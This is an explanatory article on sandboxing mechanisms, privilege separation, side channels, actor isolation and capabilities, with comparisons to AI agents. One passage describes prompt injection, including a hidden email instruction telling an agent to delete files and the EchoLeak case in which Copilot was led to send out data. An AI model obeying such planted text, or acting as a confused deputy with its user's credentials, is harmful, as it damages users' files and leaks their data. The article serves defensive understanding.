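# Sandboxing and actor isolation against untrusted code and users, and how far the analogy holds for AI agents

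## What is a sandbox, and which threats is it built against?

A sandbox is an enforced boundary around a running program. It limits which files, network addresses, system calls (requests to the operating system) or data the program can use, so that hostile or faulty code does little harm. Browsers such as Chrome run web pages in sandboxes, Android runs apps in them, and malware analysts use them to open samples. The machine or program that runs somebody else's code is the host, and the code it runs is the guest.

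For a long time the word "sandbox" had no settled meaning. In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass and colleagues (2016) searched ten years of proceedings from five leading security and systems conferences and found 101 papers that might be about sandboxes. Only 49 used the word, and 14 gave a definition clear enough to classify. Half of those definitions described a walled-off place, and the other half described the enforcement of rules about what a program may do. Maass and colleagues treated these as the "what" and the "how" of a single idea and defined a sandbox as "an encapsulation mechanism that is used to impose a security policy on software components." They preferred "encapsulation" to the more common "isolation" because isolation can mean that two programs share nothing, whereas a sandboxed program usually has to take input from outside and return a result.

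### Confinement and the first sandboxes

Lampson described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), before the word "sandbox" was used for it. A customer runs somebody else's program, called a service, on private data. Lampson assumed people already knew how to keep the service from accessing data it didn't need. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. He listed the leaks he could think of. The service can remember the data and return it the next time its owner calls, write it to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It can also encode the data in the bill, or alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use so that another program on the same machine can read the pattern from the slowdowns. This last kind of path, which nobody intended for communication, is called a covert channel.

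Total isolation, in which the confined program may call no other program, would close all of these paths, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His own rules were looser. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, any untrusted program it calls must also be confined, and the customer must determine what goes out through channels such as the bill. For covert channels, he allowed the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and capping its rate. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

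*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) popularized the word "sandbox", though Maass and colleagues found uses of it in computer security from as early as 1990. Wahbe and colleagues worried mainly about bugs in add-ons. The Postgres database accepted users' own code for new data types, and a fault in that code could corrupt the database. Quark XPress, a desktop publishing program, ran third-party extensions whose bugs made Quark look unreliable. Their technique rewrites the add-on's machine code so that every write and every jump lands inside the add-on's own region of memory. A stray write can then damage only the add-on that made it. The technique slowed programs by 4% on average.

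In this faster form, the add-on could still read the memory around it, and blocking reads as well took more time. The 1993 sandbox therefore protected the host's data from damage, whereas Lampson wanted to keep data from getting out. A boundary can do either job without doing the other. Today the usual way to keep data from getting out is egress control, which limits where data may go from inside a sandbox.

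### Whose authority a program uses

A sandbox takes away some of a program's authority, which is everything the program can do to the world through the permissions and credentials it holds. A principal is a person, organisation or component on whose behalf a program acts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) treats the principal as the unit of accountability, the entity to which a system grants access.

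Authority extends further than permission. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of Alice, who has permission to read a file, and Bob, who does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read the file even though he is not on any access list. What a program could bring about therefore depends on what other programs and users will do for it, as well as on its own permissions.

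Most programs also have much more authority than they need, in a form that is hard to notice. A program has ambient authority when it can use a permission without naming it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the Unix file system as an example. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds if the user's account may open that file. Miller and Shapiro describe a Solitaire game that needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score, yet can search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules.

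Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection, and sandboxes rely most on two of them. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." To adapt one of their examples, an airline's reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings but not to print the full passenger list, so the system should not let the agent print it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Suppose a system checks in the morning that an employee may read a salary file, and stores the result. If a manager then revokes the employee's access, a system that relies on the stored result will keep showing the file all afternoon. Complete mediation prevents this, and it also requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request.

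### A booby-trapped picture

A program that converts PNG pictures to another format has to read a complicated file format. *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, notes that the C code for reading PNG has suffered from memory-corruption bugs. If an attacker crafts a picture that triggers such a bug and a user opens it in the converter, the converter can start executing the attacker's instructions.

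If the converter runs with the user's full authority, the attacker can now:

- read every file the user can read, including saved passwords and keys;
- change, encrypt or delete those files;
- install a program that starts again at the next login;
- act in the user's accounts, for instance by sending email in the user's name;
- send anything of interest to any address on the internet.

If the same converter runs in a sandbox that permits only one input file and one output file, the bug is still there and the attack still succeeds. But the attacker can only read a picture they made, write arbitrary bytes to the output file, and waste some processor time. The blast radius, meaning the most damage a compromised component could do, shrinks from everything the user has to a single file.

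The restriction doesn't take away anything the converter needs. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names and must be able to open any file the user might have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program. Ordinary Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's authority, but `cat` doesn't need that authority to copy the file.

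In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) put this into practice by sandboxing the libraries that decode images, audio and video in Firefox. They judged that an attacker who took over an image decoder "could at worst change how images display." In their formal description of the attacker, however, they concede that the attacker might corrupt, and possibly leak, other content of the same type from the same origin (roughly, the same website). Images from the same origin share a sandbox because creating a new one for every image proved too slow. Lampson's rule about memory applies here too, since a converter that keeps running after it opens a malicious image also has access to the next one.

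The attacker also keeps the output file, which crosses a trust boundary, a line where the receiving side must check data or requests because the other side may be hostile. Narayan and colleagues found this checking hard to get right. Firefox's developers had assumed that the decoding libraries were trustworthy, so its code would accept, say, a byte count from a library without checking it. A false count could push Firefox past the end of a buffer in its own memory, outside the sandbox. Such bugs, they warn, "can nullify any sandboxing effort." Chromium addresses this by having the sandboxed process return something very simple, such as a plain block of pixels with its dimensions, which the privileged side can check with little code.

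### Four threats

The picture is one kind of attack. Designers also use sandboxes against three others, and the protection differs from case to case.

With malicious code, the guest's author is the attacker. The sandbox guarantees that the guest can do only what the policy permits, whatever its code contains, so nobody has to understand the code first. Maass and colleagues say this lets the defender vet a fairly simple sandbox instead of a hopelessly complex program. Their survey suggests that researchers don't do that vetting well. In 29 papers, the evidence for security was one kind of test plus an argument, and many of the arguments they read were essentially that the sandbox is secure because its design is secure. Over the ten years surveyed, tests of speed improved but tests of security did not.

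Honest code can have an exploitable flaw, as in the PNG case, where an attacker takes over the decoder through its input. The sandbox's guarantee is the same, but it only starts to matter once the attacker takes over. The defender has one advantage here because an honest decoder has a known job, so the policy can closely fit it. Under Chromium's rule, developers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, a programming language that does not prevent memory errors, and high privilege. A PNG decoder written in C already has the first two, so it must not have high privilege.

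A third threat is one user reaching another user's data. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, the biggest complication of shared computers is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A single sandbox around a shared service doesn't prevent this, because everyone's data is inside it. Each user's work needs its own boundary. Narayan and colleagues faced a similar problem when deciding how many sandboxes Firefox needed. If all the media libraries shared one, an attacker who compromised the weakest library would gain the powers of the most capable. If several tabs shared one, an attack could pass between tabs. They mostly gave each combination of browser process, library, origin and content type its own sandbox.

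Finally, a guest can exhaust what it shares with others by filling the disk or occupying the processor. Saltzer and Schroeder class this as denial of use, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. Restricting which files and addresses a guest may use doesn't prevent this, because the guest can run an endless loop within its own memory. The host must also limit processor time, memory and storage, and the protection extends only as far as those limits. Wahbe and colleagues pointed out that even a module confined to its own memory could close or delete files that the rest of the application needed, so they sent its system calls through trusted code that allowed or refused each one.

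### The output that the policy permits

No sandbox guarantees that the permitted output is correct or harmless. Lampson wrote in 1973 that even after the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the service may still "not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical cure short of certifying the program. He noted that wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign, but that evidence helps only if someone checks it. For example, a compromised converter could return a scanned invoice with one digit of the account number changed. The sandbox would have worked as intended, since the converter read one file and wrote one file. The loss would come later, when someone paid the invoice using authority the converter never had.

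A sandbox is more useful when the code inside it needs less privilege. Narayan and colleagues chose to sandbox decoding libraries because these need almost no privilege. They thought sandboxing the browser's JavaScript engine would be largely useless. The engine runs the web application's code, so whoever controls the engine already controls the application.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reads content and acts through tools. As a guest in a sandbox, it tends to need a great deal of access. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with passive language models, which answer a prompt and do not pursue goals on their own. The model inside an agent still only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, for example to send an email or delete a file.

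Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input and that the model follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or a file. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise new mail. One message looks like a missed-delivery notice but contains a hidden instruction to delete as many files as possible. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in one stream, as the same kind of tokens (the units of text it processes). Chhabra and colleagues cite a real case from mid-2025, EchoLeak, in which emails with planted instructions could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

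## How do sandboxes separate a program from the rest of the machine?

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the guest and the host share. Some add-ons run inside the host program, in the same memory, and only the rewriting of their instructions keeps them out of the host's data. Other guests run their own operating system and share little with the host beyond the processor and a few emulated devices. Sharing more lets a sandbox start faster and communicate with the host with less overhead, but a single mistake at the boundary then exposes more of the host.

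### Software fault isolation

Wahbe and colleagues called their 1993 technique software fault isolation. The guest and host share one process and one address space, the range of memory addresses a running program can use. A modified compiler creates the boundary between them by inserting a short sequence of instructions before every write or jump whose target it cannot determine in advance.

Suppose the add-on's data segment starts at 0x20000000 (the 0x marks a number in base 16) and covers every address that begins with the digits 20. Because of a bug or an attack, the add-on tries to write to 0x31ABCDEF, which belongs to the host. Two inserted instructions change the address before the write happens:

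```
address the add-on computed        0x31ABCDEF
AND with 0x00FFFFFF (clear top)    0x00ABCDEF
OR with 0x20000000 (set segment)   0x20ABCDEF
```

The write goes ahead at 0x20ABCDEF. It may well ruin the add-on's own data, but it can't touch the host's. Masking doesn't change an address that was already legal, such as 0x20000010, so a correct program behaves as before. But according to Tan's *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (2017), masking also hides the error, so a developer never learns which instruction went wrong. Checking the address and stopping the program would reveal that, but it takes longer.

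An attacker who controls a jump might skip the masking instructions and land directly on the write. Wahbe and colleagues made this harmless by reserving a processor register for masked addresses. Only the inserted code may change that register, and every risky write must take its address from it, so a write reached by skipping the masking still uses a legal address left there earlier. Before the host loads the add-on, a small program called a verifier checks that the finished code follows these rules. The host therefore has to trust the verifier but not the compiler. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) proves that no program can read or write outside its region if it is accepted by the ARM64 verifier of Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a recent system of this type.

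On one of the 1993 test machines, confining reads as well as writes raised the average slowdown from 4.3% to 21.8%. Programs read memory more often than they write to it, which helps explain the gap. In measurements Tan cites for x86 processors, about half of all executed instructions accessed memory, but only about a tenth wrote to it. Fault isolation saves time over separate processes when the host and the add-on call each other often. A call into the add-on and back took 1.1 microseconds, while sending one byte to another process and back took 205. When Wahbe and colleagues ran four Postgres queries that used add-on code for polygons, fault isolation added 1.7% to 5.7% to the running time. They estimated that separate processes would have added 19% to 39%.

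LFI has reduced the slowdown from full isolation. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, Yedidia (2024) fitted tens of thousands of 4 GiB sandboxes into one address space. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed adding the technique to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*. On the SPEC 2017 benchmarks, an Apple M2 processor ran 6.9% slower with reads, writes and jumps confined, and 1.6% slower with reads left unrestricted. Their later proposal for x86-64 processors reports a 7% to 8% slowdown for full isolation, though LLVM's current documentation still lists the x86-64 rewrites for memory access and control flow as unimplemented. In *Kage* (October 2026), Yedidia presented an experimental use of LFI to confine device drivers inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

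A verified LFI guest can still attack the trusted runtime that makes system calls for it, and the host code that accepts its results.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that a host translates into machine code. A guest program's pointers are offsets into its own block of memory, called linear memory, so the guest can't express an address outside it. The guest also can't make system calls. According to the *Security* page in the documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, a guest can use only the functions the host has explicitly linked to it.

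WebAssembly must stop a program that tries to access memory out of bounds, whereas masking would let it continue. Wasmtime usually does this without checking each access, by surrounding the guest's block with unmapped memory, where any access makes the processor raise a fault. According to WebAssembly's security page, the runtime enforces the limits of the whole block but not of each object in it, so an overflow can still overwrite neighbouring data inside the block. An attacker could therefore use a malicious image to corrupt an image decoder's data, but not to reach the browser's memory directly.

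WebAssembly also slows programs down, by an average of 37.5% for the wasm2c toolchain on ARM64 and SPEC 2017, according to slides from a talk on LFI published by LLVM (2025). LFI's developers were measuring a competitor, but some of them had used WebAssembly to sandbox Firefox's libraries. They link the slowdown to WebAssembly's rule that a program must stop exactly where it goes out of bounds, which rules out many optimisations based on masking. They also consider WebAssembly impractical for fast media decoders, because it can't run hand-written assembly code and has very limited support for instructions that process several values at once.

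The translator is the part most likely to fail, because one wrong machine instruction can undo the memory limits. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, 11 of which the team had found with language-model tools in three weeks. Two were critical bugs that let a program escape the sandbox. One of these was in Cranelift, a compiler whose translation rules researchers had formally verified, but the rules had changed in a later version and nobody had updated the formal model. After the team updated it, verification flagged the same bug. Neither critical bug affected Cranelift on x86-64, the most common configuration in production.

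### Language-runtime isolates

V8, Google's JavaScript engine for Chrome, can run many guests in one process by giving each an isolate, a separate heap of objects. JavaScript has no instruction for reading an arbitrary memory address, so a guest can use only the objects that V8 gives it. V8 itself enforces this boundary, both when it runs a guest's code and when it compiles that code to machine code.

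Cloudflare's hosting service, Workers, runs customers' code this way. Its *Security model* explains that each machine has to hold thousands of customers, many of whom get little traffic, and that one core may switch between thousands of them every second. Giving each customer a process could easily multiply processor use by ten. Cloudflare also says that an isolate starts about a hundred times faster than a process running Node, the usual JavaScript server program, in a container or virtual machine.

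Cloudflare acknowledges that V8 is extraordinarily complicated and has a larger attack surface than a virtual machine. V8's fixes are public, so attackers can study them before hosts have installed them. Cloudflare says it now installs them less than 24 hours after their release. It also runs free customers' code in separate processes from large companies' code, and puts each process inside a second sandbox. V8 itself now has a heap sandbox, which is designed to stop a corrupted JavaScript heap from damaging the rest of the process. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) treats the heap sandbox as a form of software fault isolation.

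### Processes and system-call filters

An operating-system process has its own address space. The kernel sets up tables that map each process's addresses to physical memory, and the processor uses them on every memory access. An ordinary process therefore can't read another's memory by guessing an address. But it can request that the kernel open files, connect to the network or start programs, and all processes share that kernel.

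Linux lets a process filter its own system calls through a mechanism called seccomp. The filter is a small program that the kernel runs before each call, and a forbidden call never executes. A filter could let an image decoder read from files that are already open while blocking it from opening more. rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026) describes the use of seccomp in Chrome, Docker and systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux machines.

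A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and raw arguments, but it can't follow a pointer. A request to open a file passes the file's name by pointer, so seccomp can allow or refuse opening files but can't make an exception for one name. This restriction prevents an attack in which the guest passes a harmless name, then swaps it after the filter's check and before the kernel uses it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes, says it "isn't a sandbox" itself, and leaves rules about files and information flow to other mechanisms.

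The kernel code behind each permitted call remains exposed. Crossing the boundary between processes is also slow. Yedidia and colleagues report that switching between processes takes thousands of processor cycles, while switching into an LFI sandbox takes tens. Android already runs its media decoders and encoders in a separate process, and they report that communicating with it adds roughly 50% overhead to audio encoding.

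### Containers

A Linux container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Namespaces provide this view. A mount namespace, for example, gives the group its own file tree, and the processes can't open a file by path if it isn't in that tree. A network namespace gives the group its own network interfaces. Container software usually adds a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time.

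The host's kernel enforces all of this, and the guest can still make requests to it. gVisor, an alternative from Google, describes such a guest as "only one system call away from host compromise." The filter helps only to the extent that it is tailored to the guest, which is hard for a general-purpose container because it has to run programs its operator has never seen. Some programs also depend on broad system calls such as `ioctl`, which sends commands to many kinds of devices.

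Cloudflare uses the same kernel features more strictly in its outer sandbox. It starts its runtime, gives the process an empty file tree, blocks every file-related system call, and only then loads customers' code. An ordinary container can't do this, because it needs the file system to start the guest program.

Amazon's Firecracker paper (Brooker 2020) summarises the traditional view that containers have minimal overhead but weaker security, while virtual machines offer strong security with high overhead. gVisor and Firecracker both try to reduce this trade-off.

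### User-space kernels

gVisor's *Security Model* gives the project's purpose as extra defence against kernel bugs. gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the guest and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program that implements system calls, memory management and threads itself. When the guest asks to open a file, gVisor redirects the request to the Sentry, which does the work and never passes the guest's call through to the host.

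The Sentry makes some host calls of its own, and a seccomp filter limits which ones. *Gvisor inside* (2018) found 55 permitted calls in a log from that time. They did not include `open` or `socket`, the call that creates a network connection. An attacker who takes over the Sentry through a bug in its system call handling is still confined, and would usually need a second bug to reach the host.

Each system call takes longer under gVisor because it follows a longer route. The slowdown is small for programs that mostly compute and larger for those that constantly open small files. gVisor also has to reimplement Linux's behaviour, so a program that relies on a feature the Sentry lacks may not run.

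### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the guest its own kernel. The processor runs the guest in a separate mode, and a hypervisor, the layer of host software that manages virtual machines, controls which physical memory the guest can use. An attacker who compromises the guest kernel is therefore still confined to the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor, or the host program that imitates disks and network cards for the guest.

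Traditional virtual machines imitate a whole computer, including old hardware that few guest systems need. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative that Amazon Web Services built to run many customers' code on the same hardware. According to AWS, Firecracker offers only a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. It doesn't support graphics or imitate the startup firmware of an ordinary PC. Leaving these out shortens the start-up time and removes code that an attacker could exploit.

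AWS says its microVMs start in under 125 milliseconds on one of its server types. Container Journal's *AWS Adds MicroVMs for Containers and Serverless Computing Frameworks* puts the memory overhead at a little over 5 MiB per microVM. These figures are low enough to give each customer's function its own virtual machine, but the start-up time is still slow for a host isolating every image on a web page.

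### Privilege separation and the broker

All of these mechanisms take authority away from the guest, but most guests need some of it back. A login server, for example, needs high privilege to check passwords, but it also has to parse data from users it hasn't yet identified. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) described a general solution, privilege separation, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* and applied it to the remote-login program OpenSSH. They divided the program into an unprivileged worker, which handles the complicated input, and a small privileged monitor, which acts as a broker by carrying out the few operations that need full authority on the worker's behalf.

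The design is now mandatory in OpenSSH. According to its documentation, before a user has logged in, the worker runs under an account that nobody can log in to, with an empty directory as its entire file tree. An attacker who takes over the worker at this stage gets that account and that directory, and can send requests to the monitor.

The worker's requests to the monitor are the weak point. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the worker's authority includes whatever the monitor will do for it. If the monitor ran any requested command as the administrator, the separation would achieve nothing, however well the kernel confined the worker. A subtler mistake would be to let a broker read any file whose path begins with `/guest/`. The worker could request `/guest/../secrets`, where the two dots mean "go up one level", and the broker would return a file from outside the directory. The broker would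 then be a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

Cloudflare tries to design its interfaces so that a guest can't express a forbidden request. If it gave guests file storage, it would hand each one an object representing a private directory, with no operation for moving up to the parent. Such an object is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants its use. Cloudflare's existing broker, the supervisor, works similarly. To load a customer's code, the sandboxed process must present that customer's encryption key, which arrives with the web request. The process can't list other customers, and it can't request their code without their keys.

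Even a carefully designed broker checks only the request. Cloudflare's outgoing proxy blocks connections to internal services and labels each request with the guest that sent it, so that staff can trace abuse. But guests may contact any public address. If an attacker takes over a guest that holds customer records, the proxy will forward those records to the attacker's server like any other traffic.

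### What leaks through a correct boundary

Data can also get out without any request to a broker. In Lampson's covert channels, a program inside the boundary deliberately signals to one outside. In a side channel, the attacker learns something from the time, power or memory that the victim's work uses, without the victim's cooperation.

Spectre is a family of side-channel attacks that exploit a processor's predictions. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts on that path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched along the way can remain in the cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can train the processor to expect that a bounds check will succeed. The processor then briefly reads a secret beyond the limit and fetches data from one of two memory locations, depending on whether a bit of the secret is 0 or 1. By timing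 access to these locations, the attacker can work out the bit, even though the bounds check was correct and the processor discarded the secret itself.

Guests that share a process are the most exposed to Spectre, because patches that protect processes from one another don't help them. Taram, Rudek and colleagues list this vulnerability among the limits of software fault isolation and propose new processor hardware to address it. Wasmtime protects some of its table lookups and branches, but its developers describe these mitigations as basic. Kernel and processor updates help protect separate processes and virtual machines, but Cloudflare says even virtual machines lack a complete fix.

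Cloudflare therefore tries to slow the attack down. Its guests' clocks stand still while their code runs, and guests can't use several threads to build a clock. In 2021, the best attack by Cloudflare's researchers leaked 120 bits an hour. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that, in 2024 and early 2025, their team used a clock on an outside server to leak up to 12 bits a second from the production service, with more than 99% accuracy. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds, compared with over two hours at the 2021 rate.

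The researchers owned both the attacking and the victim guest, and had planted the secret. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it. In September 2025 it began using a processor feature that assigns memory keys to isolates and blocks reads made with the wrong key. There are too few keys for every isolate to have its own, and Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* puts the basic protection rate at 92%. Lampson had suggested accepting covert channels if the customer could cap their rate. The Workers result shows the risk of that approach, because a cap based on the best known attack no longer holds once somebody finds a faster one.

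The costs in this table come from different machines and workloads, so they indicate rough size and not an exact ranking.

| Mechanism | What guest and host share | What enforces the boundary | Main remaining attack surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | Process, address space, kernel | Inserted instructions and a verifier | Runtime, host code that accepts results, Spectre | About 7% slower (LFI); switches take tens of cycles |
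| WebAssembly | Process, address space, kernel | Compiler and runtime | Compiler bugs, linked functions, Spectre | 37.5% slower (wasm2c on ARM64) |
| V8 isolates | Process, address space, kernel | JavaScript engine | Engine bugs, Spectre | Start about 100 times faster than Node in a container or virtual machine |
| Process with seccomp | Kernel | Kernel and processor | Permitted system calls, broker | Switches take thousands of cycles |
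| Container | Kernel | Kernel | Most of the kernel's system calls | Minimal overhead |
| gVisor | Host kernel, through the Sentry | Sentry and a seccomp filter | Sentry bugs, then its permitted host calls | Grows with the number of system calls |
| Firecracker | Hypervisor and a few imitation devices | Processor and hypervisor | Hypervisor and device code | Under 125 ms to start; about 5 MiB of memory |

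## What is actor isolation, and how does it divide authority among users and components?

The mechanisms above separate a guest from its host. A large program also has to separate its own parts from one another, and each user's work from other users' work. Many systems do this with actors. An actor is a component whose private state others can affect only by sending it messages.

### Private state, mailboxes and addresses

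*A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed actors as a foundation for AI programming languages. Hewitt and his colleagues wanted to define everything in a program, from numbers to databases, in terms of sending messages to actors. One of their simplest examples is a cell, an actor that stores a single value. Other actors can't access the cell's memory directly. They can only send it a message requesting the value or a change to it, and the cell's code determines how to respond.

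In later systems, each actor has an inbox. *43 years of actors*, a survey of these systems, describes an actor as a component that processes messages from its inbox until none are left, then sits idle until another arrives.

To send a message, an actor needs the receiver's address. Hewitt and colleagues compared actors to a society of "little men", each of whom can make requests only of those he knows. An actor that holds three addresses can therefore directly affect only those three actors, however many are running on the machine. They expected protection to follow naturally from this design, and considered actors at least as powerful for this purpose as capabilities or access-control lists, which record who may use each file. They wrote that the most important unsolved problems were those of intent and trust.

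### What Erlang gains from isolation

Erlang is a programming language that grew out of work on telephone exchanges. An exchange has to run for years without stopping and serve tens of thousands of people at once, even though its millions of lines of code contain mistakes. Armstrong (2003) saw no realistic way to remove all the mistakes, so he designed the system to limit their effects. Each activity runs in its own Erlang process, which is an actor and takes far fewer resources to create than an operating-system process. Armstrong thought a system with 10,000 simultaneous user sessions might need about 100,000 Erlang processes. These processes share no data, and a message carries a copy of the sender's data, never a pointer to it.

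If a bug crashes the process that handles one telephone call, that call ends, but the others continue because the crashed process had no access to their data. A supervising process receives notice of the crash and can start a replacement. If all the calls had shared one table in memory, the faulty code could have left the table half changed and disrupted every call. Armstrong also wanted processes to send messages without waiting for a reply, since otherwise one stuck receiver could block every sender.

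This isolation protects against accidents. The official Erlang/OTP *Secure Coding Guidelines* state that a crash affects other processes only in ways the programmer has defined. But they treat all loaded code as trusted and say that Erlang has no built-in sandbox for untrusted code. By default, a process can also use enough memory to crash the whole program. Actor isolation can work as a security boundary only if memory is safe and addresses cannot be forged.

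Erlang code can't write to an arbitrary memory address. But Erlang can also load native functions, typically written in C, which run inside the runtime, the program that executes Erlang code. Erlang/OTP's *erl_nif* manual page warns that the runtime can't provide memory protection for these functions, and that a crash in one will bring down the whole runtime. If a developer loaded a C image decoder this way and an attacker took it over with a malicious image, the attacker could access the private state of every actor in the program.

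Armstrong thought the key to security was controlling who learns which process names. He required names to be unforgeable, so that only a process that had received a name could send messages to its owner. Erlang didn't meet this requirement in practice. *Recreating a PID from a log file* (O'Keefe, 2008) discusses a standard function that turns a process identifier printed in a log, such as `<0.24454.8>`, back into an address. The manual warned programmers to use it only for debugging, but an attacker could ignore the warning.

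Miller (2006), in *Capability model?*, pointed out two more leaks. Erlang programmers commonly registered processes in a global table of names, where other code could look them up. A process making a request also usually included its own address so the receiver could reply. The receiver could then use that address to make requests of its own, and the sender's other clients could fake the reply. Miller's solution was to create a temporary process for each reply and give out only that process's address.

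A few months earlier, Miller (2006) had described in *Proposal* how to make the addresses themselves safe. Within one machine, the language's rules could prevent a program from making up an address. Between machines, an address could contain a random number too long to guess and a fingerprint of the receiver's public key, which the sender could use to check that it had reached the right process.

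The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Sandboxing untrusted code* advises developers not to run untrusted code as an Erlang process. If users need to customise an application with their own scripts, it recommends running the scripts in a separate language runtime, such as Lua.

### Separating sessions, accounts and tenants

Armstrong recommended that a program's processes match the activities it handles, so an instant-messaging service might have one process per user. Online services usually need to separate users at several levels. A session lasts from login to logout. An account holds one person's data and permissions across all their sessions. A tenant is a customer organisation, whose accounts may share data with one another but not with other organisations on the service.

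Giving each session its own process keeps the sessions' working memory separate. But their permanent records are often in a shared database, where the only boundary may be an access check that a programmer has to remember to write.

Suppose an invoicing service handles every request in a new sandboxed process. Dana, who works for a bakery, logs in and opens invoice 1042. The service confirms that Dana's session is valid, and the sandboxed process requests the invoice from the database actor. The database actor can read all invoices, so it returns 1042. Dana then changes the number in the web address to 1043, which belongs to a rival bakery. Dana's session is still valid, and the database actor also returns 1043, because no code checks that the invoice belongs to Dana's employer.

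The sandbox has worked correctly. No process has read another's memory or made a forbidden system call. Even if every request ran in its own virtual machine, Dana would still receive the rival's invoice.

The service's developers could add the missing comparison. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, they would need such a check everywhere the program reads, changes, exports or deletes an invoice, and forgetting one would make the service vulnerable again. Alternatively, the login code could give Dana's process the address of an actor that handles only the bakery's invoices, and no address for the main database. A request for 1043 would then fail even if the invoice page's programmer had never thought about tenants. Developers can divide authority this way among any components that exchange messages, including AI agents.

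### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The database actor in this example is a confused deputy, like the broker that returned a file from outside the guest's directory. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
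2. Tymshare's staff later made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics went into a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained `(SYSX)BILL`, the company's billing information.
4. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the file for debugging output.
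5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed it. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

Isolation held throughout the attack. The user never opened the billing file directly or interfered with the compiler's memory, and the compiler wrote only where its permissions allowed. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Its authority to write debugging output was supposed to come from the user, and its authority to write statistics came from the licence. But a request to open a file didn't specify which authority to use, so the operating system accepted either. This is ambient authority, and it let a user use the compiler's licence just by typing a file name. An AI agent that reads strangers' text while holding its user's credentials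 can also become a confused deputy.

A tighter sandbox would have helped only partly. If the staff had let the compiler write to STAT but to nothing else in SYSX, the billing file would have been safe. A user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics.

Hardy also considered adding checks to the compiler. The compiler couldn't reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere, or every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there. A check for BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it and became unsafe only when the staff granted the licence for another purpose. Finding the problem in advance would have meant examining every place where the compiler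 wrote a file.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. With it, the compiler could have opened the debugging file under the user's authority, and the attempt to overwrite BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained at least fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

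### The same compiler with capabilities

Hardy's solution was to stop separating a file's name from the permission to use it. A capability does both jobs.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, extended this approach to whole systems whose components may be hostile to one another. In an object-capability system, each component is an object, and it can affect another object only through a reference it already holds. There are four ways for an object to get a reference:

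- it has the reference when the system starts;
- it creates a new object and receives a reference to it;
- its creator gives it some references at birth;
- another object, which holds references to both, introduces it to a third by sending a reference.

An object can't get access by guessing or looking up a name. Miller's dissertation demonstrates this approach in the programming language E and in CapDesk, a desktop that Marc Stiegler developed in E to be safe from viruses.

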